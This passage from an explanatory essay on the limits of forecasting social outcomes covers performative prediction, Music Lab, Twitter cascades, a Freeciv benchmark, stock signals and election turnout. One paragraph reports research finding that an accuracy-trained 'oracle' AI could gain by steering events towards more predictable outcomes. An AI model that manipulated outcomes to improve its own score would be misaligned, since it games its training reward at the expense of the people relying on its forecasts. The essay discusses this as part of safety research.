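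Real voters hear about forecasts at different times and trust them to different degrees, which should smooth out most jumps of this kind. Official rules are a more likely source of them. A city that closes its schools whenever forecast infections pass a set number will respond quite differently to forecasts just below and just above that number.

A yes-or-no forecast makes people's behaviour jump in the same way. Suppose that all drivers avoid a road when the forecaster says it will be crowded and all take it when he says it will be clear, so that either forecast will be wrong. If he publishes a probability instead, drivers can respond by degrees, because some will accept a higher risk of a jam than others. Suppose the actual chance of a jam is 90 percent when he forecasts 0 percent, and falls steadily as his forecast rises, reaching 10 percent when he forecasts 100 percent. A forecast of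 50 percent then comes true, in the sense that the road is jammed on half of the days when he publishes it. Grofman (1974), in *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies*, argues more generally that if people maximise expected utility, their actions remain predictable in terms of probabilities despite both kinds of prophecy.

However, the 50 percent forecast has no skill. It scores 0.25 every day and gives drivers no information beyond the base rate. A forecaster who kept quiet might have known exactly how crowded the road would be. Here publication shortens the prediction horizon, even though the published forecast is honest and correct.

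If all drivers have the same cut-off, say a 50 percent chance of a jam, the jump returns even when the forecast is a probability. Everyone drives and the road jams if the forecast is below 50 percent, and nobody drives if it is 50 percent or above. Perdomo and colleagues use a case with this structure to show that a forecaster who keeps correcting himself may never settle. He forecasts a jam and sees an empty road, so he forecasts an empty road and sees a jam, and so on.

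Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always avoid this problem by choosing at random between forecasts. Here, he could toss a coin each day and publish either 49 or 51 percent. The road would then be jammed half the time, which matches his average forecast of 50 percent. The theorem holds however abruptly people respond, and the forecaster can learn the right mixture from experience. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. That is feasible for traffic but not for presidential elections.

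The forecasts also match outcomes only for a reader who treats 49 and 51 percent as practically the same forecast. A driver who noticed that the road was always empty on the 51 percent days would start using it on those days. If enough drivers did this, their response to the forecast would change and the forecaster would have to start learning again.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

The 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem its standard form in machine learning, under the name **performative prediction**. In an ordinary learning problem, the data come from a fixed distribution, and the aim is to find the model that predicts them best. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the distribution that results from using it, the quantity to minimise is

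performative risk = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

A *stable* model predicts the data it produces at least as well as any other model would, so it is the fixed point described earlier. An *optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable and an optimal forecast with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, and each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 2 points to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 75 percent, which comes true and has an average Brier score of 0.1875. The optimal forecast is about 83 percent. The coin then lands heads only 77 percent of the time, so the forecast is overconfident. It still scores slightly better, at 0.183, because it makes the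 coin more predictable, which reduces the average error by more than the overconfidence adds.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The coin example shows that this holds only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* applies the point to an "oracle", an AI system whose only task is prediction and whose training rewards accuracy. Such a system could gain by steering events towards more predictable outcomes. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study a training method that gives the system no credit for its influence on the outcome, and find that it leads to fixed points instead.

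Accuracy sometimes gives a forecaster no useful guidance. Suppose that a bank will fail with exactly the probability that a trusted forecaster announces. Every forecast is then correct on average, but announcing 50 percent gives the worst possible score, 0.25. Perdomo proves that a perfectly calibrated forecast can have the worst performative risk available. Announcing 0 percent saves the bank and announcing 100 percent ruins it, but both score perfectly, so the forecaster needs some reason other than accuracy to save it.

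Organisations often deal with changing data by retraining their models on the latest results. In the election example this produces the forecasts 52, 52.4, 52.48 and 52.496, with each correction a fifth of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure, and β is the fastest rate at which the measure's slope can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. When the forecast is a single number and the measure is squared error, γ equals β, so the condition becomes ε < 1, meaning that the outcome must move by less than the forecast does.

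*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasises that there is no guarantee if one of these conditions fails. Suppose the election has an underdog effect of −1.5. A forecaster who starts at 52 and corrects himself after each result publishes 49, then 53.5, then 46.75, and his error grows each time. A forecast of 50.8 would have come true at once, and someone who knew how voters respond could have calculated it before the first election.

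This matters most for long-range forecasts, because retraining needs many rounds in which people respond in the same way. The framework assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data. A bank that lends every day may nearly meet this assumption. A forecaster looking ten years ahead can correct her model only once a decade, and the public will have changed by then. She has to rely on reasoning about how people will respond.

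### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper called reflexivity the "Oedipus effect", which *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists among several names for the idea. But he based his main argument against predicting history on the growth of knowledge. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, in which Popper says he has refuted the possibility of predicting history "for strictly logical reasons". In outline, he argues that human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, that we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow, and that we therefore cannot predict the course of history.

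An article in Mises Wire notes that the second premise is the key step. A person who predicts exactly what a discovery will be has to state it, and so has already made it. Anyone who had predicted the theory of relativity in detail in 1890 would have been its discoverer. Popper argued more generally that no predictor, whether a scientist or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

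But people can often predict what a discovery will do without knowing what it will be. An engineer may expect batteries to be much cheaper in ten years because their price has fallen steadily for decades, without knowing which chemistry will bring the price down. Some quantities also depend little on new knowledge. Everyone who will be over 60 in twenty years is already alive, and a demographer can count them and estimate how many will survive. Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions. His argument therefore rules out a detailed history of the future, but it doesn't show that forecasts of particular quantities must fail.

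This limit also applies only to a predictor's own discoveries. A chemistry teacher can predict what her students will find in the laboratory because she already knows it. Similarly, a far more capable forecaster might predict human discoveries that people couldn't predict themselves, by making them first. It still couldn't foresee its own next discoveries, and history would increasingly depend on those if people made use of them. If it made discoveries much faster than people do, existing knowledge would stop being a good guide to the future sooner. Greater intelligence could therefore lengthen the prediction horizon by improving forecasts, but also shorten it by speeding up change.

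### The person who does the opposite

Scriven offers a different argument for a limit in principle. He imagines a contrarian who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. The predictor tries to infer which of several options she will choose, using information about her that includes any general laws he relies on. She knows what information he has and can work out everything it implies before she must choose. If it implies that she will turn left, she turns right. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none.

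Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because she can derive it herself. Expecting her defiance and predicting the opposite doesn't help either, because she can reproduce that step too and will violate whatever prediction he ends with. Scriven compares the result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that certain formal systems always contain an unprovable formula, however much one strengthens them. He argues that learning more about a person makes new predictions possible, but that other predictions become impossible if she learns the same things.

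The contrarian could also choose at random among n options, which leaves the predictor with one chance in n of being right. Scriven illustrates the value of this with a Cold War example. A defender who concentrates his missiles around the right city has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack. If the attacker chooses at random between two cities, the defender's overall chance is 37.5 percent. If the attacker chooses among five, it is 15 percent.

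In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson identified a hidden premise in Scriven's argument, that the predictor and the contrarian can both finish their calculations against each other. If the predictor can't finish, his failure shows only that he needed more time or a better computer. If the contrarian can't finish, she never learns which prediction to defy. But each has to work out what the other will calculate, so each task grows with the other's ability. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both can finish.

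Without that premise, the result depends on who can calculate more. For any given contrarian, some sufficiently powerful predictor could finish first and be right, but for any given predictor, some sufficiently powerful contrarian could reproduce his prediction and defy it. Lewis and Richardson grant that a contrarian with no limit would be unpredictable. But they argue that if both sides were unlimited, both would have to calculate forever, and they deny that this is possible even in principle.

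Their reply seems right, and it makes the limit depend on how much more able the predictor is than the person he predicts. With a large enough advantage, he could forecast even a determined contrarian, provided he kept the forecast from her. If he published it, she would know the forecast without having to calculate it, and his advantage would no longer matter.

Contrarians are also rare, and most social quantities depend on many people, so a voter who defies a poll out of spite hardly affects the result. Scriven answers that social scientists often deal with one person, or a few, whose decisions affect everyone else, and that a single rich contrarian could spoil a forecast about a whole group. His argument is therefore more relevant to forecasts of wars and negotiations, where a few leaders have strong reasons to surprise each other, than to forecasts of birth rates.

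### What greater intelligence adds

A more intelligent forecaster could predict people's responses to a forecast more accurately, and so find the fixed point without first publishing a series of wrong forecasts. This would help most with rare events, where there is no chance to retrain. She might also know when to keep a forecast private or state it as a probability.

But a forecaster who is usually right will have more influence, which makes her own effect larger and harder to calculate. Suppose that in the election example, people come to trust her so much that the response rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The fixed point moves from 52.5 percent to 70, and a narrow win becomes a landslide. Misjudging the response also leads to larger errors. If she overestimates it by 0.05, her published forecast misses by about a tenth of a point when the true response is 0.2, but by two points when it is 0.9. Long-range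 forecasts are especially vulnerable to such responses because people have years to change their plans. For example, a city that learns it will run short of water in 2050 can build a reservoir.

Rivals are a harder problem because many people try to profit from forecasts, and they may have the same data and similar methods. A published signal that predicts share prices tends to lose value as investors trade on it. If one trader can model the others much better than they can model her, she can allow for their reactions and keep her lead for as long as she hides what she knows. Scriven notes that even this kind of advantage shrinks with use, because acting on a secret prediction shows the opponent that he is predictable, so a predictor with good secret data should save them until the stakes are high.

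Against an equally capable rival, she faces the problem Lewis and Richardson describe. Each side has to model an opponent who is modelling it in return, which would take more calculation than either can do. She can still estimate probabilities, as good poker players do when they decide whether an opponent is bluffing. But giving both players better computers wouldn't make the game easier to predict, because each would also have more of the other's calculation to reproduce. A world with several equally capable AI forecasters in competition could therefore be harder for any of them to predict than a world in which one was far ahead.

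## Experiments that run the same social process many times

Chaos and reflexivity could both make society hard to predict, but we can't work out from theory how unpredictable any actual outcome is. An experimenter can measure this by starting the same social process several times under the same conditions and comparing the results. Suppose a song ends up with 2 percent of all downloads in half of the runs and 8 percent in the other half. A forecaster will be wrong by at least 3 percentage points on average, whatever share she predicts at the start. Better reasoning can't reduce this error if nothing she could observe at the start distinguished the two kinds of run. Reruns are therefore the most direct test for an intrinsic limit on prediction.

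### Eight versions of one music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) asked why hit songs, books and films do so much better than the rest, yet experts often fail to pick them in advance. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Most participants came from a site popular with American teenagers. The songs came from a music-hosting service, and the researchers left out any band that had toured widely. A student-radio DJ and a music editor looked through the list and recognised none of the bands.

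The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. One group, with a fifth of the participants, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight, with a tenth each, also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues called these eight groups "worlds". Every world started with the same songs, no downloads and the same mix of people, and its visitors saw nothing of what happened in the other worlds. Visitors in the first group chose independently, so the researchers used a song's share of downloads there to measure its quality, meaning its appeal to this audience.

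The researchers ran the experiment twice with different people, for 69 days and then for 83, with about 700 participants in each world. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and participants could easily ignore the download counts. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices much more influential.

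Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, the average gap in market share between two randomly chosen songs, scaled so that 0 means all songs did equally well and 1 means complete inequality. To measure unpredictability, they compared each song's market share in all 28 possible pairs of worlds:

unpredictability of a song = average of |share in one world − share in another|

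A song that took 2, 3 and 7 percent of downloads in three worlds would have gaps of 1, 4 and 5 points, and its unpredictability would be the average gap, 3.3 points. The overall figure is the average for all 48 songs. Some gaps would appear even if nobody influenced anyone, because the average song in the first run had only about 17 downloads per world. To allow for this, the researchers randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and measured the gaps between the halves.

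In both runs, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and market shares differed more between worlds than between the random halves. Both effects were larger in the second run, but the stronger social influence may not be the only reason, because the share of female participants also rose from 36 to 74 percent. Comparing worlds within the same run avoids this problem. Salganik and colleagues report that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Even a forecaster with a perfect measure of a song's quality would therefore have been unsure how successful it would be.

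The experiment by Salganik and colleagues shows a limit on prediction for a forecaster who knows the songs and the general kind of audience, and a record company rarely knows more than that before a release. They conclude that there was an inherent limit to how well anyone could predict the outcomes, however much skill or information they had. That conclusion is too strong, because a rerun holds fixed only what the experimenters controlled. The eight worlds contained different people who arrived in a different order, and the typical participant listened to just one song. Someone who knew the tastes of the first fifty visitors to a world might have predicted which songs would take an early lead there.

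### Do false leads last?

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested how far a song's lead could survive without merit. They ran a similar market with 12,207 participants and, once the songs had built up genuine download counts, inverted the ranking by swapping the counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, as in Merton's bank run. But the very best songs recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because songs they liked less were now at the top of the list.

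Van de Rijt (2019) reanalyzed these data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and found more recovery than that summary suggests. The inversion had swapped 24 pairs of songs, putting the worse song ahead in 20 of them. In all 20, the worse song's lead shrank during the experiment. Among the second half of participants, the original top song beat the song that had taken its place by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in another.

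Van de Rijt argues that a false lead survives only if influence is very strong:

share of new choices for the worse option ≥ its share of past choices

Suppose that 15 percent of people would choose option A over option B on their own, but that by chance 95 percent of the first group chose A. If seeing the previous group's choices moves each group halfway from 15 percent towards that group's share, 55 percent of the second group will choose A. This smaller majority is weaker evidence for A, so only 35 percent of the third group will choose it, and A's share will keep falling towards 15 percent. Repeatedly retraining a forecast converges for the same reason when each change in the forecast moves the outcome by a smaller amount.

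Older experiments suggest that people rarely follow a crowd closely enough to keep an error going. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to match the length of a line after everyone else had given the same wrong answer, and they repeated it 37 percent of the time. When one other person answered correctly, the figure fell to 9 percent. In a later laboratory game, participants guessed which of two urns a ball had come from. In theory, a rational player should often ignore her own ball and copy the majority. But when about 90 percent of earlier players had guessed wrong, only 77 percent of the next players guessed wrong too.

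The original Music Lab worlds also seem to have been self-correcting. Van de Rijt compared each world's ranking of the songs with the independent group's ranking and found a closer match for the second half of downloads than for the first in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first run, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.79 for samples of similar size from the independent group. In the second run, where influence was stronger, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for the independent samples. One song led in seven of the eight worlds of that run, so the winner in one world could usually have been predicted from the winner in another.

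Salganik and colleagues had found that unpredictability stayed roughly level as more people took part, and thought that a larger experiment would have given much the same result. Both findings can be right, because Salganik and colleagues measured each song's share of downloads since the start, while van de Rijt measured the order of the songs among recent downloads. He accepts that influence makes the size of a success unpredictable. A forecaster in such a market could therefore rank the songs fairly well but would often misjudge the winner's lead.

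Van de Rijt also ran an experiment long enough to see whether the correction would finish. He gave 5,068 people seven choices between two options, such as two works of modern art or two film stars running for president, and showed them invented counts in which the less appealing option had about 93 percent of earlier choices. In all seven cases, the more appealing option ended up ahead. In a smaller version, participants saw only the options that two earlier participants had picked, and the computer chose for them if both had picked the same one. This left people little chance to try the alternative, and the less appealing option kept its lead in two of the seven cases.

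In a self-correcting market, the final ranking can be easier to predict than the ranking halfway through, although predictions usually become less accurate the further ahead they are made. Early accidents affect the ranking for longer if popularity decides what people see, as when shops stock only bestsellers.

The size of the effect in Music Lab is weak evidence of how predictable elections or birth rates are. Cultural markets amplify influence more than many other social processes do, because music charts exist to show people what others have chosen and downloading a free song carries no risk. A voter who has supported one party all her life, or a couple deciding whether to have a second child, has firmer preferences than a teenager browsing unknown bands. Salganik and colleagues expect influence to be even stronger in real cultural markets than in the experiment, because advertising and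 the media add to it.

### The ceiling on Twitter

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, tried to work out how much of the error in predicting popularity comes from missing information and how much from chance. They asked how many times Twitter users would pass on a link, given only what a forecaster could know before someone posted it. In their model, success depends on quality plus luck, where quality covers every stable attribute of the link and of the person who posts it. A forecaster who knew the quality perfectly would reach

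best possible R² = 1 − (variance of success among items of equal quality) / (variance among all items)

R² is the share of the variance in outcomes that the forecasts explain. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting the average outcome. If the variance in outcomes among items of equal quality is 40 percent of the variance among all items, R² can be at most 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is luck.

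The researchers collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to 100 popular English-language sites. They fitted their models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. Information about the link gave an R² below 0.05, even when it included how well the link had done before. Basic facts about the person posting it, such as the number of followers, raised R² to almost 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on that person's recent tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data. Adding the remaining features made no appreciable difference, and this average alone did almost as well as all the features together.

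Martin and colleagues take this plateau as a sign that much of the remaining variation is luck, though they grant that new features might improve the predictions. This inference is less secure than one from reruns because their information about content was coarse. It consisted mainly of the site, the subject category and the topic suggested by the page title. It didn't capture whether a headline was funny or a piece of news surprising, which a present-day language model could estimate at least roughly.

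Because the researchers could not rerun Twitter, they simulated items spreading like infections through a network of 7 million users, a few of whom had enormous followings. Anyone who shared an item had a fixed chance of passing it on to each contact who had not yet shared it. The researchers defined an item's contagiousness as the average number of new people to whom each sharer passed it on. They simulated 8 billion cascades, 1,000 for every combination of starting user and contagiousness.

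Chance limited even a forecaster who knew exactly who had posted an item and how contagious it was. When all items were equally contagious, at levels that match Twitter, the best possible R² was 0.93. When contagiousness averaged 0.2 and varied by 15 percent between items, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each item's exact contagiousness. Martin and colleagues think this happens because some items are more contagious than average and produce larger cascades, whose size varies more by chance.

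The ceiling falls further when the forecaster has only an estimate of how contagious an item is. In simulations with an average contagiousness of 0.3, R² was 0.8 when the estimate was typically wrong by 20 percent, and below 0.6 when it was wrong by 30 percent. Small errors matter partly because they compound. If an item is 30 percent more contagious than the forecaster thinks, it will reach on average 1.3 times as many people as expected in the first round of sharing, 1.7 times as many in the second and 2.2 times as many in the third. Every item in these simulations had the same true contagiousness, so a forecaster who knew that could have ignored the estimates. The figures describe a forecaster who relies on them, and Martin and colleagues find that accuracy drops further when items differ in contagiousness.

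They conclude that the practical limit is probably close to the R² of 0.48 they reached with real tweets. But in the same simulations, reducing the error in estimating an item's appeal from 30 to 20 percent raised R² by more than 0.2. A forecaster much better at judging what people would share might therefore improve on 0.48 before reaching the theoretical limit.

The ceiling also depends on the simulation's assumption that each contact's decision to share is a random draw. A real user may not share a story because she is asleep or because she saw it the day before. A forecaster who could predict some of these decisions would face a ceiling above 0.60, but would need far more data about individual users than Martin and colleagues had.

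### Replaying a saved game

A computer game allows much stricter reruns, because a saved file records the complete state of its world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, uses Freeciv for such reruns. Freeciv is a free strategy game in which rival civilisations, here all controlled by the computer, found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Language models read a report of about 300 lines, with maps, on the state of the game at turn 60, and answer questions such as whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The game then continues, which reveals the correct answers.

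Nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25, so on average the models did worse than that at the two longer distances. They had understood the reports, since they made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself. A better forecaster could at least have corrected the models' overconfidence, so the scores don't show that the game is unpredictable at those distances.

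Lee and colleagues also tested whether more capable models kept their advantage when predicting further ahead, using a larger set of 31 models and a general index of AI capability. The correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.63 at 30 turns, fell to 0.29 at 150 and rose again to 0.56 at 210. A lasting advantage would count against an intrinsic limit on prediction, but the more capable models may have scored better at 210 turns only because they were less overconfident. With so few models, chance could also explain much of the dip at 150 turns.

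The saved file also lets researchers change one thing and see what follows, which is hard to do with history. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, a bad economy may be more likely in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, but only because an economy that was already bad helped them win. Predicting what will happen if they win is therefore different from predicting the effect of their winning. In Freeciv, Lee and colleagues copied the saved game, gave one civilisation an extra 500 gold or changed its government to a republic, and continued the game. All nine models forecast the altered game slightly better with information about the change than without it. In a separate check, however, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.360 on questions that mentioned the change of government, against 0.169 on the ordinary ones.

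So far the published results score each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so part of any difference between the original and the altered version may be luck. Lee and colleagues propose continuing the same saved game many times with different random numbers. This would separate chance from lack of skill directly. If an event happens in a fraction p of the continuations and the forecast is f, then

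expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose a civilisation survives in 70 of 100 continuations of a saved game, and a model gave it a 90 percent chance of surviving. The model's expected score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. No forecaster who starts from the saved game could remove the 0.21. The 0.04 comes from the model's own error or from facts that are in the saved game but not in the report. Repeating this at 30, 60 and 90 turns would show whether forecasts get worse because the game becomes more random or because the forecasters estimate the probabilities less accurately.

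The result would still be a horizon measured in turns. Turns of Freeciv can't be converted into years of real politics, where laws, technologies and generations change, and nor can twelve weeks of music downloads. Lee and colleagues also warn that their computer players follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to people, who adapt when someone learns to predict them. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but suggests that the game could still give a first indication of how much harder questions about cause and effect are for AI systems than ordinary forecasts.

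## What happens when people act on forecasts: field evidence

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell how much a published forecast changed the outcome. Researchers have partly solved this problem for stock markets and elections. Traders remove much of a published pattern within a few years, while voters seem to react weakly, if at all, to forecasts.

### Stock-market signals after publication

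Finance journals have described many signals that predict which shares will do better than others over the next month. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen recently to keep rising. An investor can use such a signal by buying the fifth of shares it ranks highest and betting against the fifth it ranks lowest. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, calculated what this strategy would have earned with 97 signals from 80 studies. They compared its earnings during the years each study covered, between the end of the study's data and its publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

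The period between the end of a study's data and its publication helps separate overfitting from the response of traders. Researchers who try many signals on the same data will find some that worked only by luck. These should fail as soon as new data arrive, whether or not anyone has read the study. If investors learn from the study and trade on it, returns should fall again after publication. If the return is a reward for taking risk, it should not fall again, because investors who know about the risk will still want to be paid for it.

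The average return was 0.582 percent a month in the original data. McLean and Pontiff estimate that it was 26 percent lower between the end of the data and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. Overfitting can therefore explain at most 26 percentage points of the decline, and they attribute at least the other 32 to traders who learned from the study. The traders' share may be larger because some probably read drafts before publication.

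Trading costs fell and hedge funds grew over the same decades, which could have weakened the signals anyway. When McLean and Pontiff controlled for anything that affected all the signals in a given month, the two declines became 31 and 53 percent. The total hardly changed, but the part linked to publication shrank from 32 percentage points to 22. Other evidence also suggests that traders contributed to the decline. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and short sellers concentrated more on those the signals ranked lowest. Returns also stayed higher where exploiting the signal was costly or risky, as with small and rarely traded shares.

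The signals still earned about 42 percent of their original return more than five years after publication. Because they predicted only about a month ahead, the decline shows how long a method keeps working, not how far ahead it can predict. The two are connected, since a long-range forecast based on a present pattern assumes that the pattern will last. A forecaster looking ten years ahead has to consider whether other people will have found the pattern by then.

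### Trading signals from language models

A new chatbot becomes available to all investors almost at once, while a journal article spreads among them slowly. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) used ChatGPT to score whether headlines were good or bad news for a company. The scores predicted the next day's returns, especially for small companies and bad news. A 2025 version of the paper reports that the returns from trading on these scores declined as more people adopted language models. Lopez-Lira says in i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage* that the basic version of the strategy has probably stopped working already.

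Something other than competition may have caused this decline. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) points out that the same news can move prices in opposite directions under different economic conditions. Strong employment figures might raise share prices in a recession but lower them when investors fear higher interest rates. A model trained mostly on news from before 2022 could therefore do badly later even if nobody else used it.

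Language models can still find signals that the market has missed. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) compares six methods on 973,481 news items published up to January 2026. It reports results only for news that appeared after the release of LLaMA-3, the most recent language model in the comparison, so that none of the models could have trained on that news. LLaMA-3 predicted returns better than older models and a simple word list did. Anyone can download LLaMA-3, so wide access evidently doesn't remove a signal at once, although the signal may be too weak to cover trading costs.

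Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, offer a formula for how quickly competition should erode a signal:

half-life of a signal = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which the signal fades by itself and δ is the extra decay that AI traders cause. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months without AI. In their model, the half-life falls to 18 months when about 70 percent of institutions use AI, so AI traders more than triple the rate of decay. Meng and Chen calibrated the model to published figures and tested it on simulated portfolios and fund returns, so the 18 months is an estimate, not a measurement.

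The formula is still useful because δ depends on how similar the traders' signals are. If every fund had an equally capable AI but each found a different pattern, δ would be zero and the signals would last as long as before. In this model, signals decay because many traders use the same pattern, and greater ability speeds up the decay only if it leads them to the same one.

### Election forecasts and turnout

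Some people may not bother to vote if they see a forecast that one candidate is almost certain to win. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, first showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race. Some were told that a candidate would get 55 percent of the vote, and on average they expected her to get 56.5 percent. Others were told the equivalent probability, an 87 percent chance of winning, and overestimated her share of the vote, expecting 64.6 percent on average.

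The researchers then had 1,171 people play an election game. Each player started with $15, joined one of two teams, and could pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a chance of winning for their team, both of which the researchers had drawn at random. Moving the chance of winning 20 points away from 50 percent lowered turnout by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.8 to 5.1. Moving it 40 points away lowered turnout by 6.9 points. The vote share had no detectable effect.

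An effect of 3.4 points could decide a close election, but only if it fell mostly on one side. Suppose 51.5 percent of the public support one candidate and 48.5 percent the other, and 60 percent of each group would normally vote. A 3.4-point drop in turnout among the leader's supporters alone would produce a virtual tie, while the same drop on both sides would leave the leader ahead. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between the favoured side and the other. Their suggestion that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 therefore rests on other evidence, such as the left-leaning audience of forecasting websites.

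Nate Silver objected that the first experiment showed that people are underconfident when they see probabilities. The statistician Andrew Gelman saw no evidence for this in the paper (*So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, 2020). But people who read that the candidate had an 87 percent chance of winning put it at only 70 percent on average, which gives Silver some support. They overestimated her margin and underestimated her chance of winning, and the experiment doesn't show which of these beliefs affects the decision to vote.

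Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar studies with Lucy Shen, found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. A member of the *Projecting Confidence* team replied that saying one will vote takes no effort, and that 93 percent of the team's own survey respondents had said they would. Gelman thinks Urminsky's data are too noisy to settle the matter.

Better evidence comes from experiments that check who voted. Before elections for state governor in 2010, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (*One in a Million*, 2017) showed some voters the poll with the narrowest margin and others the poll with the widest. The polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the race was, but official records showed no effect on turnout. In 2014, the researchers mailed similar information to about 125,000 people. They could rule out that a close poll, compared with a lopsided one, raised turnout by more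 than 0.8 percentage points.

These experiments used poll margins, which had no effect on the players in the game either, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's beliefs. *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (Biggers, Hendry and Huber, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion.

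The largest reported effect comes from French overseas territories that voted after exit polls from the mainland were published. According to a study that Westwood and colleagues cite, this lowered turnout there by 12 percentage points. But exit polls leave little doubt about the winner, and parties may also have campaigned less in places that voted last.

Reactions of this kind are a minor concern for most election forecasters. If a published poll lowered one side's turnout from 60 percent to 59.2 percent, the largest drop consistent with the 2014 experiment, a tied race would shift by about a third of a point, while late polls miss by 1.8 points on average. A forecast that gives one side a 95 percent chance might have a larger effect, but nobody has measured it in a real election.

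Markets can react much faster. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50 percent, and Westwood and colleagues report a short jump in US government bond yields. The mistaken forecast had changed other people's forecasts without changing the votes, and the Democrats won the House.

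### Epidemic warnings

Warnings about epidemics can change the outcome much more, because governments and the public read them in order to act. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million cases after allowing for unreported ones. The entire West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases, roughly a twentieth of the lower projection.

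Neither the forecasters' error nor the effect of their warning should be assumed to explain the whole difference between projected and actual cases. The projection assumed no further intervention or change in behaviour, and the same model indicated that the epidemic would decline if about 70 percent of patients were effectively isolated. The United States had announced that it would send some 3,000 troops to help a week before the projection appeared. The warning may have added urgency, but there was no comparable epidemic without a warning against which to measure its effect. The difference also includes any error in the model, which assumed that cases would keep growing at the early rate.

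The projection could still have helped a health minister decide how many treatment beds to open, and the minister could have judged the model by whether cases fell as predicted once enough patients were isolated. Predicting the actual number of cases was harder because it also required predicting what governments would do.

### AI traders on prediction markets

In 2026, several start-ups claimed large profits from AI systems that forecast events. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, reportedly turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. It reports that a rival, FutureSearch, had gained 6 percent since June on an initial $100,000. FutureSearch also claims to be beating the stock market.

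These are largely the companies' own accounts, and reporters are more likely to cover people who made large gains than people who started with $35 and lost it. Summer's money would have had to double about every two weeks. Luck could explain one such run among many traders, although a system that makes hundreds of bets relies less on luck than someone who wins a few big ones. Even if the skill is real, the profits don't show that AI can predict further ahead. Astral Codex Ten attributes part of the advantage to speed, since a person may need hours to find and study one mispriced bet, while an AI system can cover hundreds of markets every week.

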